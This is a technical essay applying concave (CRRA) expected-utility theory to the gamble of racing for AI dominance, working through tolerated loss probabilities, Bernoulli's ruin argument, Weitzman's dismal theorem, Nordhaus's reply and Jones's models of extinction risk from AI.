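# The weight of losing outcomes in AI race gambles under concave utility

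## The AI race as a gamble, and what concave utility does to it

An AI race is a competition between states, or between AI companies, to be the first to own systems far more capable than anyone else's. They race because they expect an early lead to grow, since the first owner could use such systems to do research, design weapons and manage an economy at a pace no rival could match. This position is called decisive AI dominance.

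A party that races for dominance in AI cannot know beforehand what it will get. It may win, it may spend the following decades under the winner's rule, or the hurry may leave too little time to make the systems safe and end in disaster for everyone. The choice to compete is therefore a gamble, called a race gamble, and it makes sense to compare it with the party's alternatives. The most attractive alternative is a guaranteed share, a settled portion of the wealth AI creates that the party receives without racing.

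### What can happen

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two superpowers that each choose either to race towards artificial superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work) or to pause. Each state can have one of three outcomes. In a safe win, it keeps its systems under control and achieves supremacy. In a safe loss, its rival does so and it survives in second place. In a catastrophe, safety fails and the outcome is ruinous for both.

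How bad a safe loss is depends on how much the winner takes. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and represent the winner's advantage with a number between 0 and 1. At the low end the loser gets much of the new technology's benefit, and at the high end the winner takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) sets the runner-up's payoff at about zero, because the first mover would in effect end the other side's sovereignty. Subordination, or life under a rival's AI-enabled dominance, covers this whole range, from mild dependence to subjugation, which is total and lasting rule without rights or exit.

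In both models, a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would harm winner and loser alike, possibly to the point of human extinction. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from this catastrophe to exceed the whole value of winning. They point out that otherwise losing control of a superintelligence could never count as worse than losing the race.

Restraint has more than one possible result too. The party that holds back may receive its promised share, or the other side may break its promise, either by racing on in secret or by refusing to share once it has won. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to stop. A party that holds back can also die in a catastrophe that its rival causes. So there are five outcomes to value: a safe win, subordination,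 a shared catastrophe, a share received, and a share promised but not delivered.

### Expected utility and concavity

The standard tool for comparing a gamble with a sure thing is expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, the expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

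EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the ranking of acts, so only the relative spacing of the utilities matters.

A utility function is concave when each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money works this way, with each further ducat worth less to a person the richer that person already is. His example was a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. It pays 10,000 on average, so a rich person should buy it, but a poor person shouldn't. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the purchase makes sense only for someone who owns more than 49,500 ducats. For anyone with less, the chance of being 9,000 ducats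 poorer outweighs the equal chance of being 11,000 richer.

Economists most often use a particular family of such functions, constant-relative-risk-aversion or CRRA utility. For consumption c it has the form

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), and u(c) = ln c when γ = 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. Everything about its curvature sits in the one number γ, gamma. The value of one more unit at consumption c is c^(−γ), so if consumption doubles, the value of a further unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. At gamma = 0 it does not fall at all, and a person with that utility function simply maximises average wealth. At gamma = 1, which is log utility, it halves, with the result that every doubling of consumption is worth the same as every other. At gamma = 2 it drops to a quarter.

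Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of gamma from 92 studies and found that publication bias makes the published values too high. After correcting for this, they found an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Government economists also need gamma to weigh the consumption of richer future generations against that of people alive now. UK guidance currently uses 1. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, put the likely range at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25.

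These figures may not hold for an AI race. They come from people and economies that faced ordinary changes in income, and applying them to thousandfold changes assumes that gamma stays constant over a range nobody has observed. The review's *Technical Annexes* derive their discount rate on the explicit assumption that a project is small next to total consumption, and Freeman and Groom want a separate welfare analysis for the very largest projects. A race for dominance is far from small. There is also a dispute about whether one number should measure both how fast extra wealth loses its value and how much a person dislikes risk. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

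The uncertainty matters because the answers are very sensitive to gamma. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks how long a society should use an AI technology that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the risk figures. With log utility (gamma = 1), the society should use it for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction and 55 times the consumption if it survives. With gamma = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. The results also depend on how bad Jones takes death to be, but the gap between the two cases comes from curvature. When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount.

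### Drexler's thousandfold growth

Concave utility entered the discussion of AI races as an argument for sharing. The engineer Eric Drexler made it in a conference talk in London: Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asked what happens to greed when AI multiplies the total stock of resources. (The title joins "utopia" to the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

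Suppose two parties each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total is fixed, one party can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15, which is a good reason to fight. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party that gets only 10% has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

With log utility, the greedy party gains ln 1.8, or about 0.59, by taking 90% of the total instead of half, whatever the size of the total. If the total grows by 50%, an equal split raises each party's utility by 0.41, less than the 0.59 from taking the larger share. If it grows a thousandfold, an equal split adds 6.9, and taking the larger share still adds only 0.59, less than a tenth as much.

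In a later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler noted that under log utility, a person with $100,000 a year should care exactly as much about going from $100 million to $200 million as about going from $100,000 to $200,000. Hardly anyone does. He concluded that the value of an outcome must depend on the situation from which a person looks at it. Raising gamma is a simpler fix that requires no such shift of viewpoint. At gamma = 2, the doubling from $100 million is worth a thousandth of the doubling from $100,000. On this reading, his observation is evidence that the relevant gamma is above 1, which makes his argument for sharing stronger than he claimed.

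The other half of Drexler's case concerns risk. In the talk, he says that trying to take everything provokes opposition, and that the gains from the attempt are negative once this is included. In the article, he adds that losses from conflict, such as global destruction, "could easily outweigh" the small gain from a disproportionate share. That may well be right. But while the small gain has a number, he gives neither a probability nor a utility for the losses. Without them, nobody can tell whether the gamble is bad by a wide margin, only for some values of gamma, or only if the loser dies.

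### How much risk of losing is worth taking

In a simple example, each outcome is a multiple of the party's present consumption. A safe win brings 1,000, and the guaranteed share is half of that, 500. For now, we assume that every way of losing leaves the party where it is today, at 1.

Write p for the probability of losing. Racing is at least as good as taking the share if

(1 − p) × u(win) + p × u(lose) ≥ u(share)

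and solving for p gives the tolerated loss probability, the highest chance of losing at which the gamble is still as good as the safe alternative:

p* = (u(win) − u(share)) / (u(win) − u(lose))

The numerator is the utility that winning adds to the share, and the denominator is the difference in utility between winning and losing. Because the fraction is a ratio of differences, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

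With log utility, the numerator is ln 1,000 − ln 500 = 0.69 and the denominator is ln 1,000 − ln 1 = 6.9, so p* is about 10%. A party with that valuation should race only if it is at least 90% sure of winning. At gamma = 2, we can drop the constant and use u(c) = −1/c. The numerator is then 0.001 and the denominator 0.999, so the tolerated loss probability falls to 0.1%. The table gives other values, and the guaranteed multiple of present consumption that would be as good as a fifty-fifty race.

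| Gamma | Tolerated loss probability | Sure multiple as good as a fifty-fifty race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no concavity) | 50% | 500 |
| 1 (log utility) | 10% | 32 |
| 1.25 | 4.1% | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 1.4 |

Two evenly matched rivals can race for a fortune of 1,000 times present consumption, with the loser staying at present consumption, or split it and get 500 times each. If they care only about expected wealth, they are indifferent between the two. Under log utility, the race is worth 32 times present consumption to each. At gamma = 2, it is worth no more than a sure doubling of present consumption.

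If the party can count on only a tenth of the total, 100 instead of 500, it would accept up to a 33% chance of losing under log utility and 0.9% under gamma = 2. The example also assumes that the thousandfold growth arrives without a race and that the party wants resources for consumption. A ruler who wants power over others may value having everything far more than having half, since half leaves a rival of equal standing. Drexler says that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for his argument. For such a ruler, the row for gamma = 0 may be closer to the truth than the row for gamma = 2, and could even understate the risk the ruler would accept.

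When there are several ways to lose, the same arithmetic works as a budget. Racing is worthwhile as long as

p × (u(win) − u(subordination)) + q × (u(win) − u(catastrophe)) ≤ u(win) − u(share)

where p is now the probability of subordination and q that of a shared catastrophe. On the right is all that racing can add, 0.69 with log utility. Each losing outcome uses up some of it, in proportion to its probability and its depth. Roussel and colleagues assume, from surveys of AI researchers, that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that a full pause carries none. Suppose, very generously, that the catastrophe only returned everyone to present consumption. It would still use up 0.15 × 6.9, or about 1.04, and the race would fail the test even for a party with no fear at all of its rival.

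The prize of 1,000 is a guess, and with log utility it makes some difference. The tolerated loss probability is 30% if growth is tenfold and 5% if it is a millionfold. At gamma = 2, utility barely rises at high levels of wealth, so replacing the prize with infinite wealth while keeping the share at 500 would raise the tolerated loss probability only from 0.1% to 0.2%. From here on we therefore keep growth at a thousandfold, so that any change in the result comes from the losing outcome. The value of 1 for losing is a much weaker guess. It assumes that the loser misses the whole expansion and otherwise lives exactly as well as today, but a defeated party could have far less than that, or be dead.

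## How utility functions treat outcomes near zero

How much a poorer loser changes the gamble depends on how the utility function behaves as consumption approaches zero.

Whether a CRRA function has a lowest value depends on gamma. If gamma is below 1, zero consumption has a finite utility of −1/(1 − γ), which is −2 at gamma = 0.5. If gamma is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Log utility, the gamma = 1 case, falls slowly, from −4.6 at a consumption of 0.01 to −13.8 at 0.000001. At gamma = 2, using −1/c, the utilities of the same two amounts are −100 and −1,000,000. Only functions with gamma above 1 have an upper limit, so no CRRA function is bounded at both ends.

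### A poorer loser in the running example

The table shows how the tolerated loss probability changes with the loser's consumption when the winner still gets 1,000 times present consumption and the guaranteed share is still 500 times. For someone who now spends $50,000 a year, the rows correspond to the loser consuming $50,000, $5,000, $500, five cents and nothing.

| Loser's consumption (today = 1) | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 1 (log) | Gamma 1.25 | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 |
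|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 0.42% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.13% | 0.001% |
| 0.000001 | 29% | 3.3% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 0.0000001% |
| 0 | 29% | none | none | none | none |

Under log utility, the acceptable probability of losing falls slowly as the loser's consumption approaches zero, because each halving of consumption lowers utility by the same amount. Winning instead of taking the share doubles consumption once, from 500 to 1,000 times its present level. If the loser stays at the present level of 1, losing instead of winning is a drop of about ten halvings, so the party can accept a one in ten chance of losing. If the loser falls to 0.01, the drop is 16.6 halvings and the acceptable probability is one in 16.6, or 6%. If the loser falls to a millionth of present consumption, the drop is 30 halvings and the acceptable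 probability is 3.3%.

At gamma = 2, where utility is −1/c, cutting the loser's consumption to a tenth makes their utility ten times as negative and reduces the tolerated probability to a tenth. For any gamma above 1, each tenfold cut eventually divides the tolerated probability by 10^(γ−1), which is about 3 at gamma = 1.5 and 100 at gamma = 3.

A party with log utility never becomes as cautious as one with gamma = 2 over any range of consumption that could occur. For it to tolerate only a 0.1% chance of losing, the loser's consumption would have to be about 10^−298 of today's. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (Levy, 2024) takes one cent as the smallest meaningful amount of wealth and $1,000 trillion as roughly the wealth of the whole world, a range of about 56 doublings. A party with log utility that could have half the world's wealth for certain should still race for all of it,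 accepting up to a 1.8% chance of being left with one cent.

### The ruin argument

The last row of the table suggests a much stronger argument against racing, one that needs no estimate of the odds:

1. A party that loses the race may face ruin, and ruin means that its consumption goes to zero.
2. Utility falls without limit as consumption goes to zero.
3. Therefore no prize, however large, justifies any chance of ruin, however small.

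Bernoulli (1954), the English translation of his founding 1738 paper on concave utility, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, calculated the most a person should stake on an even bet. Someone with a fortune α who stands to gain a should stake at most αa/(α + a), which is always less than α. With 100 ducats and a chance to gain 10,000, the limit is about 99 ducats. Bernoulli wrote that anyone who stakes the whole fortune "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain".

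But Bernoulli's definition of a fortune makes his first premise hard to satisfy, because he counted a person's capacity to earn as wealth, including a beggar's ability to beg. He observed that a man who begs ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty ducats to give up begging for good, because he would starve once he had spent them. In this sense everyone owns something "unless he starves to death". A defeated population that still eats has positive consumption, and every positive number in the table gives a positive tolerated loss probability. Only the dead have zero consumption, and whether death belongs at the bottom of a consumption scale is a separate question, since a utility function can also give it a finite value.

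"Ruin" can mean either poverty or a loss from which a party can never recover. A people living comfortably under a ruler it can never remove has suffered only the second kind, and a utility function of consumption alone gives that outcome no special weight.

The second premise describes how a formula behaves in a region where nobody has tested it. Levy offers a thought experiment about that region. You can have total wealth of one dollar for certain, or toss a coin for either one cent or all the wealth in the world. Anyone whose gamma is above 1.15 takes the dollar. Levy finds this absurd and concludes that gamma must be close to 1. (At the other end, a gamma below 0.75 implies giving up a sure $10 million for a 1% chance of owning the world and a 99% chance of having one dollar.)

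His example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. If the person can still work, then their total wealth in Bernoulli's sense isn't a dollar or a cent, and we learn little from the choice about utility near zero. If the amounts include all future earnings, then both the dollar and the cent mean starvation, and the person has nothing to lose by tossing the coin. Yet at gamma = 2, the fall from a dollar to a cent lowers utility 99 times as much as the rise from a dollar to infinite wealth raises it. So gamma = 2 can't hold all the way down to zero, though it may still describe choices between ordinary incomes, where the finance estimates of 2 to 7 come from. Levy also considers a version in which utility plunges at a subsistence level instead of at zero, and finds the same limits on the curvature. If subsistence is 10% of present consumption, then under log utility being left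 with 11% of present consumption is about as bad as being left with 1% would be without a subsistence level.

Even if both premises hold, the argument would rule out much more than racing. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines a killer asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, humanity should pay even when the chance of impact is 10^−20, or even one in a number with a million zeros. No society behaves this way, and people routinely accept a small chance of dying to drive to a shop. Restraint in the race also carries a chance of ruin, because the rival may race on. Both options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank them.

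The conclusion also conflicts with the expected utility theory used to reach it. Under that theory's continuity axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, to B. If A is winning, B is the guaranteed share and C is ruin, some loss probability above zero must be tolerable, though it may be one in a trillion. A defender of the ruin argument can reject the axiom and hold that survival takes priority over everything else. That position is coherent, but it no longer follows from concave utility, and the asteroid is still a problem for it.

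Continuity for simple gambles rules out an infinitely bad outcome, but it allows utility to fall without limit across outcomes that are each only finitely bad. A gamble with infinitely many outcomes shows why many theorists want to exclude that too. In one such gamble, the loser's consumption is e^−2 with probability 1/2, e^−4 with probability 1/4, e^−8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Consumption is never zero, but under log utility each outcome contributes −1 to the average, so expected utility is again minus infinity.

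This is an upside-down version of the St Petersburg game, which prompted Bernoulli's paper. In that game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer, whose 1728 letter Bernoulli printed, solved it by treating all sums above about 17 million ducats as equally good, which made the game worth 13 ducats. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility also gives the game a finite value, but not if the prizes grow fast enough. Levy credits Karl Menger (1934), Kenneth Arrow (1974) and Robert Aumann (1977) with the general result that any utility function unbounded above or below leads to choices that hardly anyone would make.

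A bounded function avoids these paradoxes, but it is nearly flat close to its lower limit, so a party already near the bottom loses little utility by making things worse and will gamble recklessly. The more serious problem for the race is that the case for having a limit doesn't determine where to put it. At gamma = 2, a party tolerates a loss probability of one in 100,000 if the limit is 1% of present consumption, and one in a million if it is 0.1%. Both are far below the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues take from surveys, so this party doesn't need the ruin argument to refuse that risk. With log utility, the same limits give 6% and 5%, so a party should refuse a 15% risk but accept a 2% risk. The ruin argument was meant to settle such cases without numbers.

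### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Infinite losses can also come from not knowing the odds. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption a society should give up today to gain one extra unit about two centuries from now, when climate change may have made everyone much poorer.

If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) of known width, disasters are so improbable that the answer is finite. But society has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it can't rule out that the true curve is much wider than it has appeared in the past. Averaging over all the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. This means the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size, more slowly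 than any exponential.

The value of an extra unit of consumption, c^(−γ), grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, while the probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite. More observations make the tail of the distribution thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough for the average to be finite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He thought the only legitimate escape was strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, and a party in a race for superintelligence has little such knowledge about what losing would bring.

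Weitzman's theorem is about marginal utility, the value of one more unit, and it needs only some relative risk aversion near zero. A gamma of 0.5 is enough. The choice between a race and a guaranteed share depends on total utility, for which the result is weaker. With gamma below 1, there is a limit to how bad the loss can be. With log utility (gamma = 1), expected utility is the average of log consumption, which is finite under a t-distribution after a handful of observations. Nordhaus describes a consistent earlier result by the economist John Geweke, who found that expected utility in a similar model is finite only at gamma = 1. It is not finite below 1 because of unlimited riches, or above 1 because of unlimited poverty. So uncertainty of Weitzman's kind makes the expected loss from a race infinite only if gamma is greater than 1.

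Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. His 2010 paper details these conditions. One is that consumption has infinite value at zero, which the asteroid example makes hard to accept. Another concerns the shape of the tail. Nordhaus replaced Weitzman's model with a simpler one, in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fat tail. Expected marginal utility is then finite whenever gamma is less than k + 1, and expected utility whenever gamma is less than k + 2. Both are finite when gamma = 2.5 and k = 2, but neither is when gamma = 3.5 and k = 1. At gamma = 2, every positive k gives a finite expected utility.

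Nordhaus then estimated the tail from economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, 11% of ten-year periods included a fall in output per person of at least 15%, and 1.1% included a fall of more than half. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if gamma were at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show.

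This part of Nordhaus's reply carries over poorly to an AI race. The data cover countries hit by wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices, but these countries had neighbours to trade with and other states that could help them. Liberia is the only country at the very end of the tail. Nobody has data on life under a rival with decisive AI dominance, and Nordhaus ends by listing "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve careful attention.

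His objection about policy applies better to AI races. The dismal theorem doesn't compare policies, so an infinite expected loss doesn't show which one to adopt. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroids, he notes, the infinite loss from them has no bearing on what to do. A party deciding whether to race similarly needs to know how much racing changes the chance of the worst outcomes, because some of that chance remains if the party holds back and its rival doesn't.

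Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, conceded that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe. His own model had a lower limit on consumption, which he derived from what people give up to reduce their risk of death. The limit was 1% or 0.1% of present consumption, depending on how highly he valued survival. He argued that the amount people would pay is still very large once it is made finite, and that its size depends on obscure decisions about where to cut off the tail. The table supports this at gamma = 2, where each tenfold change in the cut-off changes the answer tenfold. At gamma = 1 (log utility), moving the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.000001 only changes the answer from 6% to 3.3%. A party with gamma = 2 therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of how badly the loser fares than a party with log utility does, unless the chance of losing is so large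 that every cut-off leads to the same decision.

### What ruin aversion adds

The analysis so far uses one utility function for all gambles. A party is ruin-averse if it refuses risks of ruin more strongly than its attitude to ordinary gambles implies. Suppose a government's ordinary choices reveal a gamma of 2, and losing the race would leave it with 1% of present consumption. It should then accept up to a one in 100,000 chance of losing. Ordinary risk aversion would explain a refusal of a one in a thousand chance, but refusing a one in a million chance would mean the government is ruin-averse.

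Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that ruin aversion can be measurably distinguished from expected-utility maximisation. Maximising expected utility limits the share of utility that a party may sacrifice to avert a catastrophe, and the limit shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Only a party that sacrifices more than this is ruin-averse. The similarly named "fear of ruin" coefficient, which Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced in 1977 to describe a person's attitude to risking a whole fortune, is a property of an ordinary utility function. A person can therefore have a great fear of ruin in this sense and still maximise expected utility.

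The test requires a gamma estimated from ordinary gambles, and small gambles can give a misleading one. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that concavity can't plausibly account for people's reluctance to take gambles on the scale of $10, $100 or even $1,000, because any sensible utility function is almost a straight line over such small changes. Some other dislike of losing must explain it. An analyst who mistakes that dislike for concavity will overestimate gamma and predict too much caution about ruin, so a ruin-averse party may look merely risk-averse.

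Under loss aversion, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel a loss more than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion gives little protection against ruin. In *Portfolio Choice under Loss Aversion*, Li, Liu and Shui (2024) find that Tversky and Kahneman's standard loss-aversion function penalises large losses less than risk-averse utility functions do, and that it often leads investors to take large risky positions, sometimes without any limit. In that function, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. A government that takes parity with its rival as the reference point and believes it is falling behind may therefore gamble on the race even though it is loss-averse.

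Safety-first rules come closer to ruin aversion. The economist A. D. Roy proposed the original in 1952 for investors. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes an investor who chooses a disaster level of wealth and then minimises the probability of ending below it, provided that expected final wealth is at least that level. The rule avoids infinities and can rank two options that both carry some risk of ruin, which the ruin argument couldn't do. But it ignores how far below the disaster level an outcome falls. If that level is 10% of present consumption, the rule treats a loser left with 9% the same as human extinction.

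The rule of minimising the chance of disaster does not always favour restraint. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of subjugation, while holding back carries a 5% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of subjugation. A party that counts only extinction as a disaster should hold back, because 5% is less than 15%. A party that also counts subjugation should race, because its total risk is 35% instead of 45%.

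## Placing death and extinction on the utility scale

A party needs to assign a utility to death if it weighs disaster against a prize, but not if it only counts disasters. The utility of zero consumption is a poor substitute, because a utility function of consumption describes living people, and someone with zero consumption is still alive, even if they will soon starve. Equating the two would also make death infinitely bad when gamma is 1 or more, which is inconsistent with the small risks of dying that people accept every day. Death therefore needs its own utility, a finite distance below that of the life people lead now.

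### The constant b

Economists give it one by setting the utility of death at zero and adding a constant, b, to the utility of everyone who is alive:

u(c) = b + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), and u(c) = b + ln c when γ = 1

Consumption c is again a multiple of today's level, so today c = 1, the second term is zero, and a year of life has utility b. Adding the same constant to every outcome would not change any choice, but b can change choices because only the living get it. It measures how much better a year of life at today's consumption is than being dead.

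To choose b, economists look at what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. At today's consumption, an extra 1% of a year's consumption adds 0.01 to utility. If b is 6, a 1% chance of losing the year costs 0.06, as much as losing 6% of the year's consumption. So b is the number of years' consumption that a year of life is worth. Jones uses 6 in his main case, because estimates based on such payments put a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000. (He leaves the −1 out of the formula, so his constant is 7 at gamma = 2 and 6.5 at gamma = 3, but the functions are the same.)

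### The death point

A value for b also determines the death point, the consumption level at which the function rates being alive as no better than being dead. Setting u(c) to zero gives

c = e^(−b) when γ = 1, and c = (1 + b(γ − 1))^(−1/(γ − 1)) when γ > 1

With b = 6, the death point is e^−6 (0.25%) of present consumption under log utility, 1/7 (14%) at gamma = 2, and 1/√13 (28%) at gamma = 3. The death point rises with gamma because utility falls faster below today's level, so a smaller drop in consumption is enough to lose the 6 units of utility between today's life and death. The last column of the table gives the value of b that would put the death point at 2% of present American consumption.

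| Gamma | Death point if b = 6 | In dollars a year | b needed for a death point of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 0.25% | 100 | 3.9 |
| 1.25 | 2.6% | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 2,500 | 12 |
| 2 | 14% | 5,700 | 49 |
| 3 | 28% | 11,100 | 1,250 |

Jones notes that living standards in the least developed nations are around 2% of America's, and that most people in history lived not much worse than that. He also notes that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At gamma = 2, the average American of 1870 therefore had a utility of about 7 − 18 = −11 and would have been better off dead. In the poorest nations today, utility would be 7 − 50 = −43. These results can't be right, because people in 1870 wanted to live, and so do people in the poorest nations.

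Córdoba and Ripoll (2013) found the same problem when they fitted standard CRRA functions to data from many countries. For a sizable fraction of the world's population, the fitted functions made life "a bad rather than a good". For an even larger fraction, the value of life came out below the income a person loses by dying, which should be its lower limit. Jones credits the economist Sherwin Rosen with a similar limit, that a year of life is worth at least the year's consumption, because someone who dies loses the consumption too. With b = 6, the gamma = 2 function violates this limit for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year, and the gamma = 3 function does so for anyone below $19,200.

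Even people who lose most of their income seldom prefer to die, which counts against the high death points as a description of how rich people would see losing their income. Someone used to $40,000 a year would find life on $5,700 much harder than someone who had never had more, but defending the death points on that basis gives up the idea that one function can describe both the rich and the poor.

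Raising b lowers the death point, but at gamma = 2, a year of life in America would have to be worth 49 years' consumption instead of 6 to make life in the poorest nations barely worth living. A b of 6 and a death point of 2% are compatible only if gamma is about 1.2. That isn't strong evidence that gamma is 1.2, because the real curve may bend more sharply at high incomes than at low ones. But a CRRA function with a gamma of 2 or 3 can't roughly match both the value of an American life and the value of a life in the poorest nations.

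The part of the curve near the death point matters most in a race gamble when the loser becomes poor. At gamma = 2 and b = 6, a defeated population living on 10% of present consumption has a utility of −3, which implies that its party should prefer extinction to defeat. Some forms of subordination may be worse than death, but this result follows from poverty alone, at an income higher than that of the average American in 1870, so a party should not act on it.

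### Jones's two models

Extinction raises fewer difficulties of this kind, because the utility function only has to compare death with lives at least as comfortable as today's. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) makes this comparison.

His first model is the choice of how many years to use an AI that offers 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new level forever. One more year of use costs 1% of the utility of being alive, 0.01 × u(c). It also adds 10% to consumption, which is worth 0.1 × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit. The society should stop when the two are equal, that is, when

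u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = 10

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the new level, starts at 6, and the society should continue until it reaches 10. With log utility, this value equals 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55, by which time the society has taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. At gamma = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. At gamma = 3, the society stops after 2.4 years, with 27% more consumption and a 2% risk.

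If the AI's chance of causing extinction is 2% per year instead of 1%, the threshold falls from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. At 1%, the same society would accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Both risk figures are invented, so the one-in-three result illustrates how log utility works and isn't an estimate of how much risk real people would accept.

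In Jones's second model, a planner decides once whether to adopt an AI that would raise annual growth from 2% to 10% forever but might kill everyone at the outset. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the total welfare of everyone who will live. Jones calculates the highest probability of extinction the planner would accept. He repeats the calculation for an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once, and for one that also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

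| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If gamma is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to focus on gammas above 1.

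Longer lives have a large effect because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as they accumulate. In Jones's model, the planner discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for mortality. At a constant standard of living, the future is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this by a third, to 1/0.015 = 67 years, and the planner would accept a 25% chance of extinction for that gain alone. At gamma = 2 or 3, wealth adds only a few percentage points to the tolerated risk. If the planner is patient enough to barely discount the future, the tolerated risk rises above 90%.

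Jones concludes that people with low incomes would be more willing to gamble their lives for a much higher standard of living. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the death point. At gamma = 2, a society with 20% of average American consumption has a utility of only 2 and would accept a 71% chance of extinction for almost unlimited wealth. At 10%, it would accept certain extinction in return for nothing. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones is also concerned about the other end of the income scale, where the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and take gambles that most people would refuse.

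### Extinction in the running example

In the running example, the winner gets 1,000 times present consumption. Suppose that losing always means extinction, and that not racing leaves life as it is today. Extinction lowers the party's utility by b, or 6 units, whatever its gamma. Winning raises it by 6.9 units with log utility, by almost exactly 1 at gamma = 2, and by 0.5 at gamma = 3. The party should accept the gamble as long as the odds of extinction, q/(1 − q), are no higher than the gain from winning divided by 6. With log utility, the highest acceptable odds are 6.9 to 6, or a 53.5% chance of extinction.

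| Gamma | Utility gained by winning | Tolerated extinction risk against present conditions | Tolerated extinction risk against a guaranteed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6.9 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| 1.25 | 3.3 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 24% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 14% | 0.014% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 7.7% | 0.00002% |

This result doesn't conflict with the ruin argument, because the ruin argument relies on log utility falling without limit as consumption approaches zero, while this result depends on how far utility can rise. Once death has a fixed utility of zero, extinction can lower utility by at most 6 units, and the part of the curve below the death point no longer matters. Log utility has no upper limit, while at gamma = 2 even infinite wealth adds only 1 unit to today's 6.

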